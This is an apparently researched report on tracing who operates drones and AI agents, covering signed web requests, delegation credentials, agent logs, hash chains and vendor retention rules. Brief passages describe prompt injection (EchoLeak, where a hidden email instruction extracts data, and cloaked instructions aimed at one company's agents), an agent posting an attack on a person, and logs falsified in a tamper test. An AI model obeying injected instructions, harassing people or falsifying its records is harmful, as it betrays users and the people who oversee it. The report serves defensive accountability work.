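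| Case | Evidence leading to a person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newport News, January 2024 | Stranded drone, its photographs, a witness | Guilty plea |
| Los Angeles, January 2025 | Pieces of the drone | Guilty plea |
| Oslo, September 2025 | Pilot found at the scene | Drone seized, pilot questioned |
| Oslo, December 2025 | Pilot found at the scene | Police took control of drone and pilot |
| Charleroi, September 2026 | Drone detected, pilot found nearby | Pilot caught |
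| Leipzig, August 2026 | Explosive drone, flying equipment, scrap of glove | Two suspects identified |

Most of these pilots made little effort to hide, so the solved cases are weak evidence of how often police could catch an operator who planned an escape. Leipzig is the exception, because whoever attacked the airport presumably wanted to stay unknown but left hardware behind. In most of the unsolved cases, any drone that was there flew away.

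### Three explanations for failure

The simplest explanation for a failed search is that there was no drone. That accounts for most of the New Jersey reports and at least some of those in Copenhagen and Belgium. Searches also lead to false sightings. Someone in Copenhagen mistook a police helicopter for a drone, the Belgian minister made the same mistake about a helicopter in a video, and Sussex Police's own drones may have confused witnesses.

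Official counts can also exaggerate the problem. The Danish forces at first labelled every report "drone incident", whether or not anyone had validated it. They changed the label to "report of air observation" on 29 September and began using a new validation method the next day. They also had no clear idea how many drones normally flew over their bases. Reports increased as they posted more people to watch, so some of the increase may have come from the extra watching.

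Some of the unproven reports may still be right. Danish police left open the possibility of drones at Copenhagen, and the thermal observations at military sites are better evidence than a distant light on a phone video. For those sites, and probably for Langley, the second explanation, that a drone was there but left nothing to identify its operator, is more convincing. A drone that flies a stored route and returns home may emit no radio signal and leave no wreckage.

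But investigators often had nothing to examine because nobody had the equipment to record evidence. The Danish defence command found that its forces lacked devices to measure an object's distance and to record radar tracks, images and sound by day and night. Better recording equipment would help show whether a drone was present, but might not identify who was flying it.

The remaining possibility is that somebody had useful evidence but did not share it in time, and there are signs of poor coordination. Belgium's specialist anti-drone unit was "not contacted" during an airport shutdown, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium has an anti-drone unit, but it was 'not contacted'*, although the federal police replied that they deploy it only after careful analysis. In Denmark, Copenhagen's police collected data for the districts' investigations, but the North Zealand force had not handed over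 its conclusions by June 2026. The armed forces' evaluation also did not include other authorities' investigations.

Poor coordination is the least supported explanation for the unsolved drone cases. Better coordination might have put a police officer near a pilot sooner, but in none of these cases has anyone later produced another agency's record naming the operator. Usually, nobody had made such a record. Poor coordination fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better, because OpenAI already had the records.

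### Blaming a state without publishing proof

When no person can be found, governments sometimes name a country. In September 2025, however, Frederiksen called the Danish incidents hybrid attacks (hostile acts short of open war) but did not directly say who was responsible. Francken said the Kleine Brogel sightings resembled a spying operation but that he did not know whose, according to AP's *Belgium’s defense minister says drone flights near an air base could be* (2025). A few days later Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, linked the Belgian sightings to a European plan to fund a loan to Ukraine with Russian assets frozen in Belgium, saying there was "no other way to interpret it", according to SpaceWar.

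Another interpretation was that some of the drones did not exist. The frozen assets gave Russia a motive, but that does not establish that a flight took place. Pano later accused Francken of exaggerating the sightings and attributing them to Russia without evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan*, the programme also criticised a €50 million anti-drone scheme that Francken had launched without a public tender.

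Germany had a much stronger case when it formally blamed Russia for the Leipzig attack at the start of September 2026. Investigators had an explosive drone, and the nearby Antonov gave Russia an obvious reason to attack. But the government's public reasoning was thin. i24NEWS's *Russia behind failed Leipzig airport drone attack, Germany says following investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation found a "professional" level of technical expertise that could only indicate Russian involvement. Such expertise narrows the list of suspects, but other states and some criminals have it too. The public learned the details about the two suspects, which point more directly to Russian intelligence, through the press.

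Germany closed the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin, and Russia's consulate in Bonn. Belgium backed these measures, according to Business AM's *België steunt Duitsland na poging tot Russische droneaanval* (2026). The Russian embassy had already dismissed the incident as part of a "new wave of anti-Russian hysteria".

Governments have good reasons to act before publishing all their evidence. The proof may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and revealing it could endanger the source or end the access. The suspects may be in a country that will never hand them over, so a trial might never happen. When the Copenhagen case closed, Denmark's justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, said that the adversary in hybrid warfare does not reveal itself, so some questions may stay unanswered. A state that attacks through hired criminals benefits if its targets respond only when they have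 proof that would satisfy a court.

The objection is that outsiders cannot tell a well-supported accusation from a guess. If ministers blame Russia for a drone that turns out to be a helicopter, people will have more reason to doubt them when someone finds a real bomb. Public accusations may also produce more sightings, because frightened people watch the sky more. Wammen's argument, taken too far, makes an accusation impossible to disprove, because a lack of evidence then counts as a sign of a clever enemy.

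Officials are also under legal pressure to guess who is operating a drone. The Danish defence command notes that only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so an unauthorised drone is normally a police matter until someone knows whose it is. The choice between a police and a military response can therefore depend on the operator's identity, which investigators do not yet know.

Governments could reduce the risk without exposing their sources. They could publish whether they have a physical drone, whether more than one kind of sensor recorded it, and how confident they are about who operated it. Germany could have published a photograph to show that it had a drone from the Leipzig case, while Belgium could not have done so for Kleine Brogel. The public would then have known to treat the two accusations differently.

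## Identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier is a label tied to one running agent. Others can read it and, if it is signed, verify it. It would give a victim something to look up, as a Remote ID serial number does for a drone. The most developed system in 2026 is the signed web request, which reliably identifies the service an agent comes from. Most ways of identifying the particular running agent, or the person behind it, are still proposals.

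### What an identifier attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every running instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently because their users want different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the history of one Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s.

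An identifier could also attach to something larger than an instance.

| Attached to | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the model's files | Narrows the list of vendors, but many operators may share the model |
| Software or service | The web address of a shopping assistant | Gives a company to contact |
| Running instance | A number for one session | Separates one customer's agent from another's |
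| Account or person | A code for a user's account | Leads to the operator, if the account details are true |

The identifier in the 2024 design has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The company that runs the system would attach a description of it, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that started this one or that it started. The list does not include the user's name, and Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure. In most cases, an investigator would take the instance identifier to the company, which could look up the account.

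They claim only modest benefits. In one of their scenarios, the police use identifiers to trace an agent that makes scam phone calls. The police could probably have traced network addresses instead, so the identifiers only save time. But that could matter a great deal to a victim as small as the bicycle-parts firm, whose case is unlikely to get a full investigation.

An identifier is useful only if others can trust it. Someone might alter it in transit, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against invention. To prevent copying, the issuing company must also tie the identifier to what the agent sends. An unsigned name does little to identify an agent's operator. In Arbel and colleagues' home wifi story, the agent that approved the illegal connection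 called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody admitted to running it.

### How a website checks a signed request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also published the DRIP scheme for drones, is developing Web Bot Auth, a system that lets agents sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works.

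Suppose that the retailer in the bicycle-parts example rents its price-monitoring agent from a software company. A signed request to the parts firm would involve these steps:

1. The software company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. When the agent wants a page, its software signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the name of the parts firm's site, the address of the software company's keys, a fingerprint of the key, and the signature's start and expiry times.
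3. The agent sends the request together with the signature and these details.
4. The parts firm's server fetches the public keys from the address, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the one with the matching fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature with that key. If it is valid, the server can log the address as the sender's identifier and limit or block later requests from it.

After the flood, the firm's log would contain the software company's domain and a cloud address that may have several layers of owners. The firm could block the agent straight away and write to the company in the morning.

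A server that stores keys by fingerprint alone could still attribute a request to the wrong company. An attacker sends a request under its own domain, so that the server saves the attacker's key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives a well-known company's address. The server finds the saved key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the well-known company. That company could not notice, because the server never contacts its domain. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

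A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that address signed those details. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also drop one domain and switch to another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A signature also doesn't show that an AI was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, much as a program can log in with a person's password.

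The minimum signature is also weak evidence of what the agent did. It covers the name of the site but not the page or any text that the agent submits. If MJ Rathbun had uploaded its attack on Shambaugh with a minimum signature, the site or anyone else with a copy of the request could have attached the same signature to a different text until it expired. The operator could therefore plausibly have denied sending the attack. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. They also let an agent sign a hash of the text, which would tie the signature to that text, but they do not require this because most automated requests only read pages. Sites that let agents post, pay or delete things should probably require a signed hash. They should also save a copy of the sender's public keys with their logs, since companies are supposed to take old keys down.

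Someone who steals the software company's private key can sign requests as that company, and the draft includes no way to revoke a key. The company can remove the key from its domain, but other sites will accept it until their saved copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. Short-lived signatures do not help, because the thief can keep making new ones.

A signature is therefore a good reason to question a company but does not prove it was responsible. Chan and colleagues similarly warn against relying on identifiers alone, because innocent users may lack the expertise to show that the system has failed. The company's logs would help. If they contain no record of the request, either someone has stolen the key or the company is hiding something.

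### Adoption and gatekeepers

Web Bot Auth is behind schedule. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications for final review, but the group only adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft on 1 September. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators can publish details about their bots. Operators write their own cards, so investigators should check the details.

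Companies have started using signatures without waiting for the standard. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs a programme for signed agents. Akamai, which offers similar services, checks signatures and lets customers allow, challenge, delay or block each verified bot. Payment companies are building related systems. In an announcement from Akamai (2026), a Visa executive describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as the identity layer for agents that buy things.

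Most web traffic remains unsigned, even though machines now send 57.4% of requests, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). Meunier and Major stress that website owners learn nothing from a missing signature. The sender may be a person, an old program, or an agent whose operator does not want to be found.

A signature usually identifies a service with many customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites see the intermediary but not the user behind it. If a popular assistant signs every customer's requests with the same key, a shop with one abusive visitor has to tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses the assistant. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

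This code may be even more useful for attribution than for blocking. If the service derived the code from the customer's account, a victim could quote it in a complaint, and the service could presumably find the account in seconds, without the difficult step of matching the agent to a model session. The code would not help with self-hosted agents or with services that refuse to send it. Rijo also reports that a new coalition, whose members have not been named publicly, is taking agent identity to the IETF. The coalition may need a separate group for any work on users, because Web Bot Auth's charter excludes authenticating the person an agent works for.

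Signed requests could also give a few companies control over which agents can use the web. Many sites leave decisions about bots to firms such as Cloudflare and Akamai, and *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that agents' access depends on how intermediaries enforce the rules. One of the draft's two authors works for Cloudflare and the other for Google. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets and optional identities for agents that pay for access (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). A company that helps decide which agents count as trustworthy and also handles their payments has a commercial interest in those decisions.

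The main reply is that the protocol is open. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without permission, and any site can check signatures itself. Under its IETF charter, the group is also supposed to avoid creating bottlenecks. This reply is only partly convincing, because a student's new agent could sign every request correctly and still be turned away for lack of reputation by a site that admits only familiar names.

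Chan and colleagues recommended letting agents without identifiers use services and reserving strict requirements for activities such as large payments and contacting people. This would give gatekeepers less power, but it would also leave many harmful agents unidentified, including the one that flooded the parts firm. Sites could still limit how quickly unidentified agents make requests, which would have kept the parts firm online but not shown it who was responsible.

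### Tying an agent to a person

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding, which means checking a person's or company's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They note that the linked party could be someone other than the user, such as an insurer that has agreed to take responsibility for some of the agent's actions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking AI agents to their users by extending the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, connects the two and limits what the agent may do. If a customer authorised an agent to spend up to £20 on a brake cable before Friday, the shop could check that the authorisation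 was genuine and refuse an order for a £2,000 bicycle.

Unlike a signed request, a delegation credential shows an investigator that a particular user authorised the agent, and for what. The user would find it hard to deny having sent the agent at all.

A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, which identify its user rather than the hijacker. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, since an agent that may only read prices cannot order anything, even if an attacker has misled it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the related point that the web's new identity systems show a site who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

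*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would put a delegation token in each web request. An agent could then read a newspaper its user subscribes to without revealing who the user is. The token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A thief could use a copied token without stealing a private key, so the token is weaker evidence of who sent a request than a fresh signature on each request would be.

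These systems depend on a company that already knows the user. Decentralised identifiers are meant to avoid that dependence. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator creates such an identifier from a public key, without applying to a central registrar. The identifier leads to a document containing the public key, and the operator proves control of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents badly because operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed.

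An investigator can learn almost nothing about the operator from a decentralised identifier alone, though. One person could create thousands in an afternoon, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid ones at negligible cost. A verifiable credential is more useful because it is a signed statement in which someone else vouches for a fact about the holder, such as which company owns the agent. The site then has to decide whose statements to trust, so decentralised identifiers don't remove the need for an authority. Ramil and colleagues add fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour to detect an operator who secretly swaps one model for another. An investigator trying to find the operator would mainly need another part of their framework, a time-limited delegation from a human.

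Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a company-like entity that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it had a digital certificate. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could trace the certificate to the A-corp's owners, which would provide the "thin" identity that ties an act to a human.

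This should work well for contracts and loans, because a bank can refuse to lend to an agent without a certificate. It would work badly for the harms that MJ Rathbun and the price-monitoring agent caused, because an agent doesn't need legal recognition to insult someone or overload a server. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect people to prefer agents that are hard to trace back to them, and argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough. The same limit applies to every identifier described here, because operators have much less reason to identify their agents when the agents can act without anyone's agreement.

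### When one agent starts others

A single task may involve dozens of agents. In the scam-call scenario from Chan and colleagues, the user's main agent creates sub-agents through several vendors, and each sub-agent calls different victims. If every sub-agent's identifier links to the agent that created it, the phone company's records lead back to the main agent and then to the user.

This works only if each vendor records the link. A vendor can see when one agent on its system starts another, but not when the user's own program feeds text from that vendor's session into a session with a second vendor. Chan and colleagues accept that users could break the link by copying text by hand. Vendors might catch some of this by comparing the inputs of a customer's different sessions, but that would be intrusive, and they would consider it only for high-stakes uses.

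Organisations now use agents that delegate to other agents, usually without records that an outsider could verify. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains that rarely have cryptographic checks, and that nobody has clearly assigned responsibility. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different organisations find one another and share work. Each agent publishes a card listing its abilities and how others must authenticate themselves, which helps other agents choose a partner. However, Kurtz and Krawiecka find that the protocol lacks verifiable accountability for delegated work. They also describe the ARIA model, which records every handover as a separate, verifiable relationship.

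Web Bot Auth can record part of such a chain, because one request may carry several signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser on another company's machine. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation for a later document.

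An investigator may not need to distinguish the sub-agents to find their operator. If a thousand of them sign with the retailer's key, the parts firm knows enough to complain to the retailer. Separate identifiers help investigators work out what went wrong, for example which sub-agent an attacker hijacked. OpenAI lacked them on its package server, where many workloads shared one credential.

Sharing the operator's identifier is riskier when a sub-agent belongs to someone else. In the wifi story, the homeowner's assistant consults an outside network-mapping service with its own AI agents. If those agents carried the homeowner's identifier, the homeowner could be blamed for the service's mistakes. But an investigator might never learn who requested the work if the agents carried only the service's identifier. A signed record of each handover, with both parties' identifiers and the limits on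 the task, would show who requested the work and who took it on, and leave a court to decide who was at fault.

### Privacy and hidden names

People can have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, such as to read about an illness or, for a journalist, to watch a company's website for changes. A permanent identifier would let sites connect these visits even if it contained no name, just as the ASSURE researchers followed drones from month to month by serial number. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking with cookies, and warn that a long-running agent could reveal a lot about what its user likes.

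They also worry that others could use identifiers to influence particular agents. Advertisers might try to make an agent recommend their products, and political groups might try to use it to sway its user's vote. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* cites a July 2026 report by the trade publication Digiday that Time had already started serving ads to AI agents. An attacker who had learned which tricks work on one company's model could show malicious instructions only to that company's agents, so a person who checked the same page would see nothing wrong.

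Agents gain little protection by hiding their identity, because sites can often recognise them anyway, as the tests by Fayolle and colleagues suggest. But recognising a type of agent is different from recognising one person's agent. A permanent personal identifier would make it possible to target an individual, which is a strong argument for using a different identifier on each site.

Web Bot Auth largely avoids the problem by not identifying individuals. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company, a role or an automated service, because a key tied to an individual could be used to track them. This protects the users of a large assistant fairly well, but gives less protection to a hobbyist who runs one agent from a personal domain.

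*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a more private system, which would let a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests without tying any request to a particular sender. It could have kept the parts firm's server running, but it would not have helped anyone find the retailer. The system might suit most sites well, since their owners want the unwanted traffic to stop and have little interest in suing. It would suit a bank or a telephone company poorly, because a single request there can do serious harm.

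A compromise is to hide the operator's name until someone makes a lawful request for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorised parties might see the identity behind an agent, or that a website might learn only that a real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary could check the operator's identity, issue a different code for each site, and record which name each code belongs to. A victim would report the code, and a court could order the intermediary to disclose the name. DRIP provides a similar arrangement for drones.

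The list would attract thieves, and Chan and colleagues warn that overreaching governments could force companies to reveal users' names. Slow access could also make the list much less useful, as happened with the American drone registry. An intermediary for agents would face requests from victims and courts in many countries, and would need rules about which requests to obey.

Many victims would not need the operator's name. The intermediary could forward a complaint to the operator, or ask the company running the agent to stop it, without revealing who the operator is. The parts firm mainly needs the retailer to fix its agent, so a complaint forwarded within minutes would help it more than learning the retailer's name two days later.

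## Logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did

When an agent carries no identifier, or one that leads only to a company with many customers, investigators have to work from logs. To connect two parties' logs, they need something distinctive that appears in both.

| Who keeps the record | What it usually contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Account, session and response identifiers, times, the model's inputs and outputs, including the tool calls it requested | Whether the agent carried out those calls |
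| Agent software, often on the operator's machine | Instructions, transcript, tool calls and results, errors, credentials | Protection from an operator who wants to edit or delete it |
| Hosting provider | Who rented the machine, its network addresses, when it ran | What the agent read and wrote |
| Affected platform | Account, source address, time, full content of the action | The model and the instructions behind the action |

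*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain why an agent caused harm: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. It recommends that developers and deployers store every input and output by default, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location data. It also calls for a record of how the agent got access to each tool. This record is especially useful for attribution, because a login that the user supplied may help investigators identify that user, while an account that the agent created for itself may not identify anyone.

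One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The public advisories did not include Copilot's logs, so outsiders could not see how Copilot had processed the email. When someone hijacks an agent, the log of what its model read may contain the only surviving copy of the hijacker's instructions.

### Matching a post to a model session

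Suppose an unfamiliar account posts a false accusation of fraud on a platform at 14:03:07. The platform logs the time, the text, the account name, the source address and the post's identifier. A model vendor can search its own log for the time, text and identifier.

The time of the post alone leaves too many candidate responses. Suppose the vendor's models return 2,000 responses a second, agents post within ten seconds of a response, and one response in 1,000 contains a command to post on this platform. The ten seconds before the post then contain 20,000 responses, about 20 of which include such a command. Matching the text of the post should identify the right one, because the model normally writes the post as part of the command.

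The post identifier can provide a second match. The agent's software usually sends the platform's reply back to the model so the model can choose the next step. If the reply includes the new identifier, the vendor's log will contain it moments later. Other agents may read the post afterwards, so the vendor should look for the earliest session that contains the identifier. There may be no such session if posting was the agent's last action. *Hearsay*, a study of agent logs (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), notes that the final tool result of a run never goes back to the model.

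Clock errors matter most when the vendor has no text to search. If the platform's clock could be two minutes wrong in either direction, the vendor has to search 250 seconds of logs instead of ten, and the number of candidate commands rises from 20 to 500. The vendor can still find the right command if it has the text, but otherwise it has no basis for singling one out. An operator can create the same problem by using software that holds posts for a few hours before publishing them.

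An operator can defeat an exact text search by having another program reword or translate the model's output. The vendor could search for similar text instead, but it would find more unrelated sessions, especially if the post was short or commonplace. Searching for the post identifier might still work, unless the program also removes it from the platform's reply.

Shared credentials can lead investigators to the wrong party even when they find the correct match in the logs. If a start-up uses one vendor account for all its customers' agents, the vendor's log leads to the start-up, which then has to find the customer in its own records.

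If the operator uses several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, a vendor that finds nothing in its logs has not necessarily ruled itself out. It may have deleted the session or never stored its text. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a missing entry proves something only if the record is complete for the period in question.

Zhao constructs an example in which a firm's agent emails documents. The agent, the server that grants it permission and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and the same hash of the attachment. Because the hashes match, investigators can reliably link the two entries even if the clocks disagree slightly.

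Investigators cannot fully trace two other emails in the example. For one, the agent's log lacks the reference number that should connect it to the other records, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The other email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The agent may have sent it by a route that wasn't logged, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators who assumed that the agent sent everything from its account could blame the wrong sender.

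### Standards for tracing agents

Joining records is much easier when the parties log the same identifier. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the relevant logs. The victim of someone else's agent usually doesn't have this ID because the agent doesn't send it to the platform.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing common names for these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include an agent ID, a conversation ID and a response ID for each model call. An investigator with the operator's log could give the response ID to the vendor and ask for the matching call. The conventions make message content optional and warn that it probably contains sensitive personal information. A company that follows the defaults may therefore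 have a good record of its agent's model calls but not the text that a victim could recognise.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still in development. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. An IETF draft on agent identity, which Zhao calls AIMS, lists seven minimum fields for audit records. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log with only these fields could show that an agent posted something at 14:03:07 but not what it posted.

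In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs to close the gap in records of handovers between agents. The logs would record which agent acted, its instructions, its outputs and its developer. To find an operator, investigators would also need to know the account each agent ran under.

### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it after the complaint. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digest, or hash, of the one before, so later changes show. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, computes

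digestₙ = H(digestₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ entryₙ),

where H is the hash function SHA-256, n is the entry's number and ‖ means that the parts follow one another. Here is a three-entry chain with invented, shortened digests:

| Entry | Contents | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:58, agent reads a news page | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:03:06, agent posts an accusation of fraud | 3f9a | b71c |
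| 3 | 14:03:20, agent reads the replies | b71c | 52e0 |

Suppose the operator changes entry 2 to "agent posts a weather forecast". The digest of the new text is 08d4, which does not match the b71c stored beside it. The operator can replace that b71c with 08d4, but entry 3 still contains b71c. To hide the edit, the operator has to update entry 3 as well, which changes its digest from 52e0 to, say, c693.

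The three entries are now consistent again, so the chain alone doesn't reveal the change. Only someone who saved 52e0 beforehand can detect it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes such a log for robots controlled by language models, therefore includes periodically signing the latest digest or storing it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. After a serious incident, an investigator should ask for the latest digest straight away, even if the operator needs weeks to produce the log.

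A hash chain cannot show that entries were true when the software wrote them, or that it left none out. If the agent's software had originally recorded a weather forecast falsely in place of the real event, the chain would still verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for a tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### How complete agent logs are

Dai and colleagues tested this limit by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making it falsify its own record. In 14 runs aider omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log the software itself wrote.

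Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and prompted the model to send only one, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or one other left replies missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all the agents in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

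These gaps are less serious for attribution than they look from the numbers, because the software had rejected the missing calls and they had no effect outside it. But the vendor's log would contain replies that the operator's log lacked, and an investigator unaware of the fault might suspect the operator of deleting evidence. The study covers only five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for days and restarts after crashes could easily have worse records.

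People often miss false entries in an agent's records, even when they read carefully. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people identified 37% of the altered copies by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Comparing each record with a separate log of the traffic between the agent and the model worked far better. In the test with GPT-5.5, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

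The vendor's log, which an operator cannot edit, can serve as that separate record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's stored copies of all 708 GPT-5.5 calls, and these matched their independent log byte for byte. But the researchers already had the account and the identifier of every call, so their result does not show how easily a victim could find the right session.

A vendor's log also contains only what the agent's software sent to the model. In another experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the traffic log contained the false result. A malicious operator could similarly tell a model that a real website was a practice site. The vendor's log would then look harmless, and only the victim's log would show that the site was real.

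### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, but they do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in regulated products.

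From those dates, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system. The page lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. The required fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

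Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops or markets the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The law does not specify the technical details. In September 2026, Zhao found one relevant international standard at the final-draft stage and a European one still awaiting approval.

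These duties will probably help little when the operator is unknown. An agent that monitors prices or writes code for a hobbyist would not normally count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably would, but a rejected applicant usually knows which employer used it. The model vendor may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so these articles may not require it to keep the log that a victim most needs. The Act should help more once investigators know the operator and want to establish what went wrong.

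### How long vendors keep logs

Vendors' own retention policies therefore often determine whether the logs still exist when a victim complains. Anthropic's retention rules, described in *API and data retention* and other help pages, vary widely with the product and the customer's contract.

| Use of Anthropic's models | What the company stores | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard API use | Inputs and outputs | Deletion within 30 days |
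| "Covered Models", including Claude Fable 5.2, under standard terms | Inputs and outputs | 30 days |
| Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Sessions that safety systems flag | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Zero data retention | Safety classifier results, but normally no inputs or outputs | Text not stored after the response |

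Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company will delete data from ordinary API use within 30 days, but its developer documentation says that by default it does not retain conversation content. If a victim discovers a harmful post after six weeks, the vendor may no longer have the records to search for it.

Keeping records of flagged sessions for longer helps mainly with obvious misuse. A session that plans an attack may trigger a safety classifier, but a badly configured price monitor looks like ordinary work. Records of careless operators' sessions are therefore likely to be deleted first, although these sessions are often the easiest to trace while the records exist.

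Under zero data retention, the vendor discards the text after returning the response. It presumably still has billing and usage records, but these might only let investigators match an incident to customers by time, which leaves too many candidates. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer this arrangement only to approved customers, which may reduce misuse. The vendor therefore probably knows who these customers are, but that doesn't help a victim if the vendor can't tell which one was responsible.

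In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business customers objected, and within three months the company offered an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers can now keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

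OpenAI has tested a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. The data could stay on the customer's machines, or with OpenAI, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

These systems give businesses much better control over confidential data, but they are worse for attribution. The vendor's log is valuable because the operator cannot change it. If the log is in the operator's storage, a victim has to know who the operator is before asking for it, and a malicious operator may be able to delete it.

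Victims may also approach the wrong company. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic could then truthfully report no match even though its model wrote the post.

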